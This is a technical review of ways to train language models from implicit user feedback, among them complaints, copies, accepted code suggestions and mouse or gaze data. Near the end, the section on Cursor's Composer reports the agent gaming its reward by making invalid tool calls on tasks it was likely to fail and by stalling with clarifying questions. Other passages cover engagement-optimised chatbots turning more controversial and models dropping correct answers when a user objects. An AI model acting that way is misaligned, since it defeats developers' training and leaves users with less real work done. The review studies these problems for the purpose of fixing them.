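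To avoid training on OpenAI's output, they then replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were training. But the users' complaints were about the original answers. A user who wrote that ChatGPT's essay was too short may now appear to be complaining about a Llama essay of the right length.

Many requests are never followed by a complaint, so the second version of RLHI doesn't require one. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores them with the user's persona in its input. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. The scores can therefore reflect the user as well as the text, but only through what a language model could infer from the user's earlier messages.

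For the main test, Jin and colleagues held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original, so a 50% win rate means the new answers did as well as the originals. The last two columns show scores on standard benchmarks, which involve no particular user.

| Training | Fit to persona | Overall, for this user | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
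|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 52.5 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites that used the complaint | 54.6 | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Ranking by reward model, no persona | 52.7 | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Ranking by reward model, with persona | 61.0 | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The complaints clearly helped in the user-based test, but they account for a minority of the gain. Training on rewrites raised the overall win rate by 19.5 points, compared with 13.8 points when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint. On the standard benchmarks, the complaints added about one point or less. Personas also made little difference on those benchmarks, but they improved the fit to individual users by about eight points. Adding the user's persona to the rewrite-trained model's prompt during the test raised its overall win rate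 to 54.9%.

The same Llama model wrote both the original answers and the new ones, so much of the improvement probably came from filtering the pairs. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original. They also dropped pairs in which the rejected answer was short or scored very badly, and pairs with a large gap between the two scores, which they take as a sign of an ambiguous request. Without this filtering, training on rewrites gained only 2.5 points in the user-based test and 3.3 on the standard benchmarks. They report gains of 23.4 and 17.7 with filtering, though their main results imply about 22 for each. RLHI needs no ratings from users, but it relies heavily on a reward model to filter their corrections.

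The user-based test also favours RLHI somewhat, because the judge received personas inferred with the same prompt as in training. Ten participants, who judged 50 answers each, confirmed part of the result. They preferred the two RLHI models to Llama without further training 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but they did not compare RLHI with training that ignored the complaints.

### Self-distillation: scoring the answer again in hindsight

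RLHI has to generate a new answer for every complaint. In the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the model instead goes back over the answer already in the log and calculates how probable each token (a word or part of a word) would have been if it had known the user's next message. They call the model with this extra knowledge the hindsight policy. The training signal for each token is:

A = log [ P(token | conversation, follow-up, earlier tokens) / P(token | conversation, earlier tokens) ]

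Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. This is called self-distillation because the model learns from its own better-informed judgement, whereas distillation normally means training one model on another's output.

In an example from the paper, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes-or-no answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented.

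| Token | Probability before | Probability in hindsight | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.80 | 0.04 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 |

The largest correction falls on the comma, where the answer went wrong. Making the comma less likely makes the alternatives more likely, including stopping after "YES". The word "water" receives a smaller penalty because it follows naturally from the comma. A thumbs-down would normally count against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

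Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the part of WildChat that Shi and colleagues had selected for signs of feedback. They repeated the training with 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Selected conversations | Random conversations | Qwen3-4B | Selected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
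| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Most of these changes are small, and the paper gives no error bars for them. The smaller model improved a lot on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts. Still, the results are encouraging for a method with no filter, reward model or stronger model to imitate. The gains can't come from copying the answers in the log, because ordinary SFT on those answers cut the smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. However, the paper reports no control with mismatched follow-ups.

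The method adapted to individual users much faster. One user, simulated by Qwen3-8B, wanted short, casual summaries suitable for beginners. The trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. In another run, the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. A third experiment introduced three compatible preferences one after another, and the model learned each new one without forgetting the earlier ones.

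These users were unusually helpful because they were instructed to comment briefly on whether the answer suited their tastes. Real users mostly move on to another request, so adapting to them would take many more messages. The judges assessed only style, not factual accuracy.

### DRIFT: complaints as a supply of bad answers

DRIFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, also builds preference pairs from WildFeedback. The rejected answer is the one a user complained about. The model in training generates the chosen answer, given the complaint and an instruction to improve. After a round of DPO, the updated model generates new chosen answers for the next round. Before the first round, the model trains on 491 pairs in which a user complained about one answer and was satisfied with the next.

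Two rounds raised the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench and its AlpacaEval win rate from 37.7% to 46.6%. Part of the AlpacaEval gain came from length, because the trained model writes longer answers and LLM judges tend to score those higher. Corrected for length, the win rate rose from 39.7% to 42.7%, and the 491 starting pairs alone had already brought it to 42.1%. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the corrected win rate was 44.9% after two rounds, lower than the 45.8% reached with the starting pairs alone.

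The wording of the complaints hardly mattered. When the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint or the instruction to improve, it scored 51.0 on WildBench instead of 51.7. DRIFT also worked on UltraFeedback, a dataset that contains GPT-4's scores for answers rather than users' complaints. The larger model scored 59.3 on WildBench after training on UltraFeedback, compared with 58.3 after training on users' complaints.

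A simpler explanation is that the new answers were better because a newer model wrote them. Most of the old answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, one version of which scores 30.0 on WildBench, far below the untrained Qwen's 48.7. Wang and colleagues prove that DRIFT keeps improving the model under certain conditions, one of which is that the chosen answer is often clearly better than the rejected one. This condition was likely met here, but a developer training on complaints about its current model couldn't count on it.

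### What the methods assume

| Method | What the follow-up contributes | Source of the better answer | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | Text to predict | The model's estimates for each possible answer | Replies depend on whether the answer was right |
| RLHI, rewrites | Instructions for a revision | A rewrite by the same model | The complaint fits the answer, and the reward model catches bad rewrites |
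| RLHI, ranking with a persona | Evidence of the user's general tastes | The best of 64 answers | Past messages reveal what the user wants now |
| Self-distillation | Context for scoring each token again | No new answer | The model interprets the message correctly and should follow it |
| DRIFT | A sign that the answer failed | A new answer from the current model | New answers are usually better than the rejected ones |

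Self-distillation relies most on the model's own judgement. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under assumptions they call idealised, the method maximises what the user values. One assumption seems backwards, namely that users are more likely to write a given message after an answer that already does what the message asks. People write "I said YES or NO only" after a long answer, so the message is evidence that the answer was long. The method works because the prompt tells the model to use the message as guidance, so the complaint serves as an instruction rather than as evidence of what the earlier answer was.

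Self-distillation uses every follow-up, whether or not it contains a correction. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more selective in *OpenClaw-RL*. A judge model votes on whether each follow-up signals success or failure, and decides whether it contains a meaningful correction. If it does, the judge condenses the correction into a short hint, which the model being trained uses to score its tokens again. They argue that extracting hints from every message would produce poor hints and destabilise training. Far more answers therefore receive a success-or-failure score than a hint, and the method trains on both.

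### When the user is wrong

The early experiments largely avoided this problem by giving whoever provided the feedback information that real users don't have. Li and colleagues showed their teachers the correct answers. In one of the RLHI experiments, simulated users pointed to the faulty step in each of 10,000 incorrect maths solutions without giving the answer, but they took their complaints from human annotations of the errors. Training on the model's corrected solutions raised its average on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

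*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested how models respond to an objection that contains no information. After every multiple-choice answer, right or wrong, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen3-8B had answered 70.5% of the questions correctly. With up to 1,024 tokens to reply, it abandoned 12.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.1% of its wrong ones. Per 1,000 questions, it lost 89 right answers and gained 127.

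With only 96 tokens, the same model lost about 91 and gained 65. This is worrying for self-distillation, which immediately rescores the original tokens, with no room to reason about whether the user is right. The comparison is only an analogy, because Lee studied behaviour in conversation and did not train on the objections. Real users presumably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, which would make their complaints more useful than Lee's.

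Stronger models have more to lose. If c is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, an uninformed objection raises accuracy only when

accuracy before the objection < c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-8B with long replies, the limit is 0.431 / (0.431 + 0.126), or 77%. A model that behaved the same way but was right 90% of the time would get worse.

In RLHI, the reward model gives some protection by rejecting rewrites that it scores below the original. The rewriting prompt also instructs the model to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, but it doesn't mention factual mistakes. Self-distillation has no such filter, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it can't distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation. After training, Qwen3-8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was essentially unchanged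 (36.5% against 36.6%). So WildChat's users don't seem to have taught it many falsehoods, though the test doesn't measure whether it gives in to users more readily. DRIFT did not noticeably increase toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, but Wang and colleagues did not test truthfulness.

### When the request has changed

RLHI is particularly prone to this error because the classifier that detects feedback compares two of the user's requests, and its input doesn't include the model's answer. It can detect that the requests concern the same task, but not whether the earlier answer was bad.

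In one of the paper's examples, a user building a fictional world asks what wearing a hood signifies, then asks how different social classes see it. GPT-4o classified the second question as a renewed attempt with feedback, and Jin and colleagues defend that choice because the question reveals a perspective the user cares about. But a satisfied user could just as well have asked it as the next question. If so, training on the rewrite would teach the model to answer questions the user hasn't asked yet. The reward model might not penalize this, since an answer that covers more ground can easily score higher.

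Self-distillation handles a complete change of subject well. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the signal was close to zero for every token. Related follow-ups are harder to handle, because they can produce a strong signal. When a user asked for the draft email in a formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received large penalties. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe this as learning to write work emails more formally, which is sensible if the user always wanted a formal email. But another of their examples begins with a request for a "short, friendly email". If that user later asked for a formal version, the same penalties would train the model to ignore the original instruction.

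### When users speak only for themselves

Jin and colleagues looked for consistent preferences among 5,000 WildChat users. Half wanted long, informative answers, while 36% wanted short ones. About 60% wanted expert-level answers, and 24% wanted something a beginner could follow. A single model trained on everyone's corrections would learn from contradictory feedback. This may partly explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi found that using complaints to rewrite answers helped with short questions but hurt with longer ones.

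Personas are a partial remedy, because they attach each correction to a description of the person who made it. But a persona requires several earlier conversations, so new users don't benefit. Personas also slightly reduced how well the rewrite-trained model followed the request itself, from 45.5% to 44.5%, perhaps because users' usual tastes sometimes conflict with what they want at the moment. Training on data from 1,268 users also gave better results than training on the same amount of data from 10, which suggests that the model learned more than a few people's habits.

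In the personalization experiments with self-distillation, each simulated user had their own model. That model quickly reversed its style when the user's tastes flipped, which is useful for one person, but in a shared model, two users with opposite tastes could keep undoing each other's changes. Separate models would avoid this but require considerably more storage and computing. *OpenClaw-RL* reports that its agent aligned with a user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions, but its users were also simulated. In RLHI's user-based test, the corrections and histories came from real people, but o3 judged the answers on their behalf.

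## ImplicitRM: learning from copies and clicks when silence is ambiguous

A user who copies an answer usually found it useful, so a model can learn from the copy even if the user writes no correction. But people also leave many useful answers uncopied, so a missing copy doesn't necessarily mean the answer was bad. ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models, estimates how likely it is that the user liked an uncopied answer. Earlier work on chatbots treated people's reactions as direct measures of quality.

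### Laughter, long replies and joy

For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 small chatbots online and collected about 14,000 exchanges. They turned people's reactions into rewards, such as the sentiment of a reply, the number of times it contained "ha", and the length of the conversation. They trained a separate chatbot on each reward, using a KL penalty, and had crowdworkers rate the chatbots on five seven-point scales.

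The chatbot trained on sentiment scored highest, with 15.4 out of 35. Those trained on laughter and on manual up and down votes both scored about 13.0. The margins of error were roughly 1.5 to 1.8 points, so this order is only suggestive. Laughter was extremely rare in the conversations, and votes were even rarer, although the researchers had told people to vote.

The rewards also changed how the chatbots talked. Without the KL penalty, one chatbot asked a question in every turn, because questions were part of its reward, and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. With the penalty, the chatbots wrote realistic sentences but became more cheerful and polite. People reacted better to them than to the starting model but did not rate their quality any higher.

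In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used BlenderBot's public logs, which contain 3.1 million messages from the chatbot. They trained classifiers to predict how the user would respond to a message, such as whether the user would reply. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate replies, and a classifier selected the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared these replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and GPT-3.5 labelled the behaviour in the replies.

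| How the reply was chosen | Wins minus losses (points) | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot's usual reply | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Most probable candidate | +3.0 | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User likely to reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User likely to write at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User likely to write at least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
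| User likely to write at least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that keep the user talking did not improve quality and made controversial replies more common, perhaps because people respond to provocation. Aiming for long user messages improved quality the most but also produced more unfriendly replies; long messages can be angry ones. Aiming for joy improved quality nearly as much and halved the share of controversial replies. Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot which avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice. They also tried to use the number of later messages as a signal but could not train an effective classifier for it.

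Picking the best of 20 candidates is fairly mild optimisation. Reinforcement learning would optimise much harder for high classifier scores, so the side effects would probably be larger.

### What an uncopied answer means

In the BlenderBot experiment, a user who stopped replying counted as dissatisfied, even if they had found what they needed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, designed ImplicitRM to avoid this mistake. The researchers, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and several universities, use copying as their example, but the method is also meant for clicks, shares and similar actions. They model a copy as a product:

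Y = Y* × T

Y is 1 if the user copied the answer, Y* is 1 if they liked it, and T is 1 if they were in a position to act on liking it. A copy occurs only if Y* and T are both 1. The propensity is the probability that T is 1. Recommender research had already used this form. In *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019), for instance, a click requires that the user saw an item and that it was relevant to them.

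Suppose users like 60% of a certain kind of answer and the propensity is 10%. If liking and acting are independent, 1,000 such answers divide into four groups.

| Group | Liked (Y*) | Acted (T) | Copied (Y) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 540 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 360 |

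The term "negative and active" is a little confusing, since these users did nothing visible. They would have copied an answer they liked, but they did not like the one they got. The log only separates the 60 copied answers from the other 940. Users liked 540 of those 940, so labelling every uncopied answer as bad would be wrong 57% of the time.

The propensity also varies with the kind of answer. People copy code and facts into other documents, but they rarely copy a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it. If users like 60% of coding answers and copy 40% of those, the copy rate is 24%. If they like 90% of chatty answers and copy 5% of those, the rate is 4.5%. Because of this selection bias, which also affects thumbs ratings, a reward model that predicts copies would score the coding answers higher, although users liked the chatty ones more often.

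The formula assumes that users never copy a bad answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that accidental clicks break this assumption. People may also copy a doubtful claim to check it elsewhere, or a mistake to show a colleague.

### Estimating liking and acting together

ImplicitRM makes two estimates for each answer, the probability p that the user liked it and the propensity a. If the user copied the answer, it belongs to the positive and active group. If not, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities of the other three groups:

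positive and passive: p(1 − a) / (1 − pa)

negative and active: (1 − p)a / (1 − pa)

negative and passive: (1 − p)(1 − a) / (1 − pa)

The method also adds a tiny constant to keep the divisions stable. With p = 0.6 and a = 0.1, the three probabilities are 0.574, 0.043 and 0.383.

These probabilities replace the missing labels. Let L be the total probability of the two positive groups and A the total probability of the two active groups. For a copied answer, both are 1. For an uncopied answer in the example, L is 0.574 and A is 0.043. The two losses are ordinary cross-entropy with these soft labels:

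preference loss = −[L × log(p) + (1 − L) × log(1 − p)]

propensity loss = −[A × log(a) + (1 − A) × log(1 − a)]

An uncopied answer thus pulls p towards 0.57 instead of towards zero.

A frozen language model converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Two small neural networks use this list to calculate p and a respectively. For each batch of answers, the program works out the group probabilities from p and a. It then holds those probabilities fixed while it adjusts both networks to reduce their losses. After training, the developer keeps the preference network as a text-only reward model.

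### One copy rate, many explanations

Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would get if they knew whether each user liked the answer. The theorem holds only if the group probabilities are correct. In the example, 6% of answers have a label of 1 and 94% have a label of 0.574, so the average label is 0.60, the true share of liked answers.

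But the group probabilities come from p and a, which are what the method is trying to learn. Suppose the networks start with p = 0.1 and a = 0.6. This also predicts a copy rate of 6%. The label for an uncopied answer is now 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.94, or 0.043, and the average label is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.043 = 0.10. The preference network already outputs 0.10, so training has no reason to change it. The same happens for any pair whose product equals the copy rate:

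pa + (1 − pa) × p(1 − a) / (1 − pa) = p

The data therefore can't distinguish an answer that most people like but few of them copy from one that few people like but most of those people copy. The two losses are also mirror images, so exchanging p and a fits the log equally well. If both estimates start at 0.5 and move in equal steps, they both end at the square root of the copy rate. That would be 0.49 for the coding answers and 0.21 for the chatty ones, which is again the wrong order.

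Statisticians know this problem well from other fields. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) call separating the two factors "clearly impossible in general". They show that it becomes possible if both factors follow logistic curves with different parameters, but even then one can't tell from the data which curve belongs to which factor. ImplicitRM uses neural networks, which are more flexible than logistic curves.

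The usual solution is to give the propensity model less information than the preference model. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that if each example can have any propensity, nobody can tell a low propensity from a low chance of being positive. It suggests letting the propensity depend on only some of the features. But ImplicitRM's two networks take the same numbers from the same frozen model as input.

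Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, show how much this can matter. They simulated patients whose records contain a diagnosis only if the patient had the condition and doctors found it before the records ended. One method modelled illness and the chance of a recorded diagnosis separately. When both parts of the model received all the features, it ranked a random ill patient above a random healthy one 57% of the time, barely better than chance. When the diagnosis part received only the features that affected diagnosis, this rose to 90%, matching a model trained on the true outcomes.

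In search engines, varying the order of results is another way to separate the factors. Users click a result only if they look at it and it is relevant, and whether they look depends partly on its position. According to *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a model can fit every click perfectly while rating all results as equally relevant, if each result appears only in circumstances that no other result shares. Showing the same results in different positions links the data, which makes it possible to recover their relative relevance.

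A chat product could similarly vary how prominent the copy button is. This would measure the effect of the button, but not how much more often people copy code than conversation, because a developer can't change the kind of answer without changing the answer itself. To estimate that difference, the developer could ask a random sample of users whether they liked each kind of answer. If 60% say yes and 6% of similar answers get copied, the propensity is about 10%, provided the people who respond are typical.

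A propensity that depends only on the prompt does little harm in policy training, where the reward model compares answers to the same prompt. But answers to one prompt can differ in how easy they are to copy. Users are more likely to copy a neat table than a thoughtful question, so a policy trained on copies could learn to write tables where they are not wanted.

### Simulated users instead of real copies

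ImplicitRM's experiments used existing ratings rather than records of users copying answers. Wang and colleagues split three public datasets at the median rating and counted the better half of each as liked. They used helpfulness for HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall score for UltraFeedback, and the severity of potential harm for PKU-SafeRLHF. Harm severity is an odd substitute for copying, since people rarely copy an answer because it is harmless.

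They then simulated copies, setting the chance of acting to 1 for a liked answer and 0.5 for a disliked one. This violates the model's assumption that acting and liking are independent once the prompt and answer are known. Real users may violate it too, because someone writing a report might both value a good answer more and copy it more often. In the simulation, though, the violation has little effect on the data, since a disliked answer never produces a copy.

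A more serious problem is that the researchers added or removed copies at random to control what share of liked answers had them. As the paper's appendix describes it, every liked answer then had the same chance of a copy, whatever it was about. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) describes this constant propensity as unlikely in many real situations. The simulation therefore tests whether ImplicitRM can handle missing positive labels, but not whether it can correct for people copying code more than conversation.

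In Weng and Engelhard's simulation, when propensity was constant, a plain classifier that counted every undiagnosed patient as healthy ranked patients correctly 90% of the time. The method that modelled both factors with all features did so only 24% of the time, far worse than guessing, probably because each of its two parts had learned the factor meant for the other. ImplicitRM did not fail this way in its tests, but the theorem does not explain why.

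### Better scores and safer answers

The table shows R² on answers with their original labels. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than giving every answer the average score.

| Dataset | Every uncopied answer counted as bad | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

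ImplicitRM had the best R² on all three datasets, although some other methods had a lower average absolute error on the first two. The default frozen model was already a reward model, which should make the task easier, but the gains also appeared with five ordinary language models. With Qwen3-32B, for example, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0.61 to 0.81.

R² exaggerates ImplicitRM's benefit if the aim is to rank answers. Suppose users like half of all answers and copy half of those they like. A simple reward model could give every liked answer a score of 0.5 and every disliked one a score of 0. Its ranking would be perfect, but its R² would be only 0.5 because the scores of liked answers are too low. Doubling every score would fix this. In the UltraFeedback experiments, ImplicitRM's lead in R² over the simple method was about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers were copied and 0.10 when 90% were,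 as one would expect if much of the lead came from correcting the scale. Wang and colleagues report only measures like R² for the reward models, not how often each ranks two answers correctly.

Freezing the propensity network lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.79 to 0.65, which ImplicitRM presents as evidence that propensities differ between answers. But the frozen network may just have had the wrong average propensity, and the simulation gave all liked answers the same propensity. A version that learned one propensity for the whole dataset would have been a better comparison.

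The reinforcement learning results are stronger evidence that ImplicitRM improves rankings. The researchers trained two chat models with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt and adjusts for their spread, so doubling all rewards makes no difference. They then used DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge what share of the models' answers to harmful requests were safe.

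| Reward model used in training | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: every uncopied answer counted as bad | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: SelectMix, a rival method | 90.3% | 94.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B: every uncopied answer counted as bad | 90.8% | 92.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-4B: SelectMix, a rival method | 95.8% | 95.3% | 86.7% |
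| Qwen3-4B: ImplicitRM | 98.2% | 98.7% | 89.7% |

The improvement holds for both models on all three tests. But the judge counts any refusal as safe, and none of the tests measures whether the models still help with harmless requests. The paper doesn't give scores for the models before this training. A more useful experiment would train on records of real users copying answers and ask a random sample of users which answers they preferred.

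### Cursor Tab: learning from rejected suggestions

Some products record a clearer negative signal than a missing copy. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025), so the company has a great deal of data on accepted and rejected suggestions.

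Cursor uses these reactions to train the policy directly, without a separate reward model. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40% the expected reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions.

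The training method needs reactions to the current model, so Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their responses and updates the model again, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, while the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

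Cursor avoids ImplicitRM's central problem because it wants to predict whether programmers will accept a suggestion. A suggestion that a programmer ignores didn't help, even if it was correct and the programmer liked it. But a chat developer wants to know whether users liked an answer even when they had no reason to copy it.

Acceptance is still an imperfect measure, because a programmer may accept code and delete it later. So Cursor also looks at what users of Composer, its coding agent, do afterwards. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report, without margins of error, that after similar training the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

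Composer also learned to avoid negative feedback. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

In another case, the agent put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward to stop the decline. Meta's reward models had the opposite bias, favouring long answers over useful questions.

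## IFLLM: adding mouse and eye movements to the text

Most people who read a chatbot's answer neither copy it nor accept it with a key press, but on a computer they still scroll, move the pointer and look longer at some lines than at others. For IFLLM (Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models), Chang and colleagues recorded these movements and tested whether they reveal which of two answers a person prefers. ImplicitRM uses behaviour only as a training label, but the IFLLM reward model takes it as an input, so the study directly tests what a text-only reward model misses.

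### How the recording worked

The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to chat with language models about Wikipedia topics, aiming for ones that people had heard of but did not know well. Each worker first clicked buttons around the screen while a webcam filmed their face. A program called WebGazer learned from these clicks to estimate where on the page the worker was looking.

Workers asked at least three questions about each topic. In some tasks one model answered, and in others two answered side by side. About ten times a second, the website recorded the pointer position, the gaze position, and which character of the answer the worker was looking at. Before asking the next question, workers had to rate the answers and, when there were two, say which they preferred.

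The researchers removed 24 of the 83 workers for inattentive reading and weak summaries of their conversations, which left 59. The paper reports 1,336 tasks, including 695 side-by-side comparisons, but elsewhere calls them "questions". "Questions" fits better, because the experiments use exactly 695 pairs, and 695 tasks with three or more questions each would have produced over 2,000. If so, the pairs come from at most about 230 conversations.

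### Reading to the end

People tended to read further into answers they liked and to spend more time on them. If someone reads answer A to the end but stops after one sentence of B, the recording suggests that they prefer A, even before they rate either answer. The reward model takes the position of the furthest character the person reached as one of its inputs. The predicted chance that they prefer an answer rises with this number, but barely changes near the start or end of the answer.

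The mouse pointer is a useful guide to gaze mainly when answers are long. To scroll through a long answer, the reader has to move the pointer into its text box, whereas a short answer fits in the box and can be read with the pointer anywhere. In the IFLLM recordings, pointer and gaze were only weakly correlated for short answers but strongly correlated for medium and long ones. Web researchers already rely on this link. *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements* (Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva, 2025) describes the mouse as a fairly reasonable proxy for gaze, especially on pages of search results.

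IFLLM's instructions, which appear only in an appendix, encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking. Part of the link between pointer and gaze may therefore come from workers following those instructions. Ordinary users would still scroll, but they have no reason to trace the text with the pointer.

Reading time is also ambiguous. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to record 24 people reading pairs of answers from an existing preference dataset. The readers spent slightly longer per word on the answers that the dataset's annotators had rejected, perhaps because those were harder to follow. The preferred answers were longer, so a reader could spend more total time on them but less time per word. A reward model that treats every long look as a sign of interest would sometimes reward confusing prose.

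### From 55% to 64%

Chang and colleagues summarised each recording as a list of features, such as reading time and furthest character. They gave these to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees. For comparison, they trained text-only reward models, including ModernBERT, a language model often used for classification. The table shows how often each model picked the answer the worker preferred. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

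| Model | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without training on these data | Text | 53.0% |
| ModernBERT | Text | 55.5% |
| ModernBERT | Text, mouse and gaze | 59.0% |
| Random forest | Text lengths and gaze | 60.9% |
| Random forest | Text lengths and mouse | 62.7% |
| Random forest | Text lengths, mouse and gaze | 64.2% |

The random forest did better than models given the full text, although the only information it was given about the question and answers was their lengths. Only the second ModernBERT model used both text and behaviour, and it scored 3.5 points higher than the version without behaviour. The larger rise, from 55% to 64%, therefore does not come from adding behaviour to text.

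With 695 pairs, each accuracy has a 95% margin of error of nearly 4 points. The best random forest got ten more pairs right than the one without gaze, so it is unclear whether the webcam data improved accuracy. Its lead over text-only ModernBERT is about 60 pairs, which is harder to dismiss as sampling error.

### How much of the lead is real

Some of that lead comes from the way the researchers chose the features. They began with well over 100, trained a random forest on all 695 pairs, and kept the 50 features it relied on most. They then ran cross-validation, which divides the pairs into five groups and tests a model on each group after training it on the other four. So the workers' choices in every test group had already influenced which features the model would use.

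Suppose a researcher has 100 features that are pure coin tosses. Each one matches the workers' choices about 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points over 695 pairs, so the best of the 100 will match about 55%. If the researcher picks that feature and tests it on the same pairs used to pick it, it will seem to work, although it predicts nothing.

The random forest with all the features avoids this problem. Its accuracy was 60.7%, 5 points higher than text-only ModernBERT, which is barely statistically significant for a sample of this size. Dropping useless features can also improve a model, so the true figure may lie between 61% and 64%. Selecting the features separately within each training set would have resolved this uncertainty.

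The same people probably also appear in both the training and test data, because the researchers describe splitting the data by pair rather than by worker, and 27 people completed 80% of the tasks. A model could learn the habits of a few busy workers and do worse on new people. Leiva, Arapakis and Iordanou (2021) criticise earlier mouse-tracking research for this kind of overlap in *My Mouse, My Rules*, a study of what pointer movements reveal about people. The overlap may matter less here, since adding which of the five busiest workers had made a choice as an input to the random forest did not improve its predictions.

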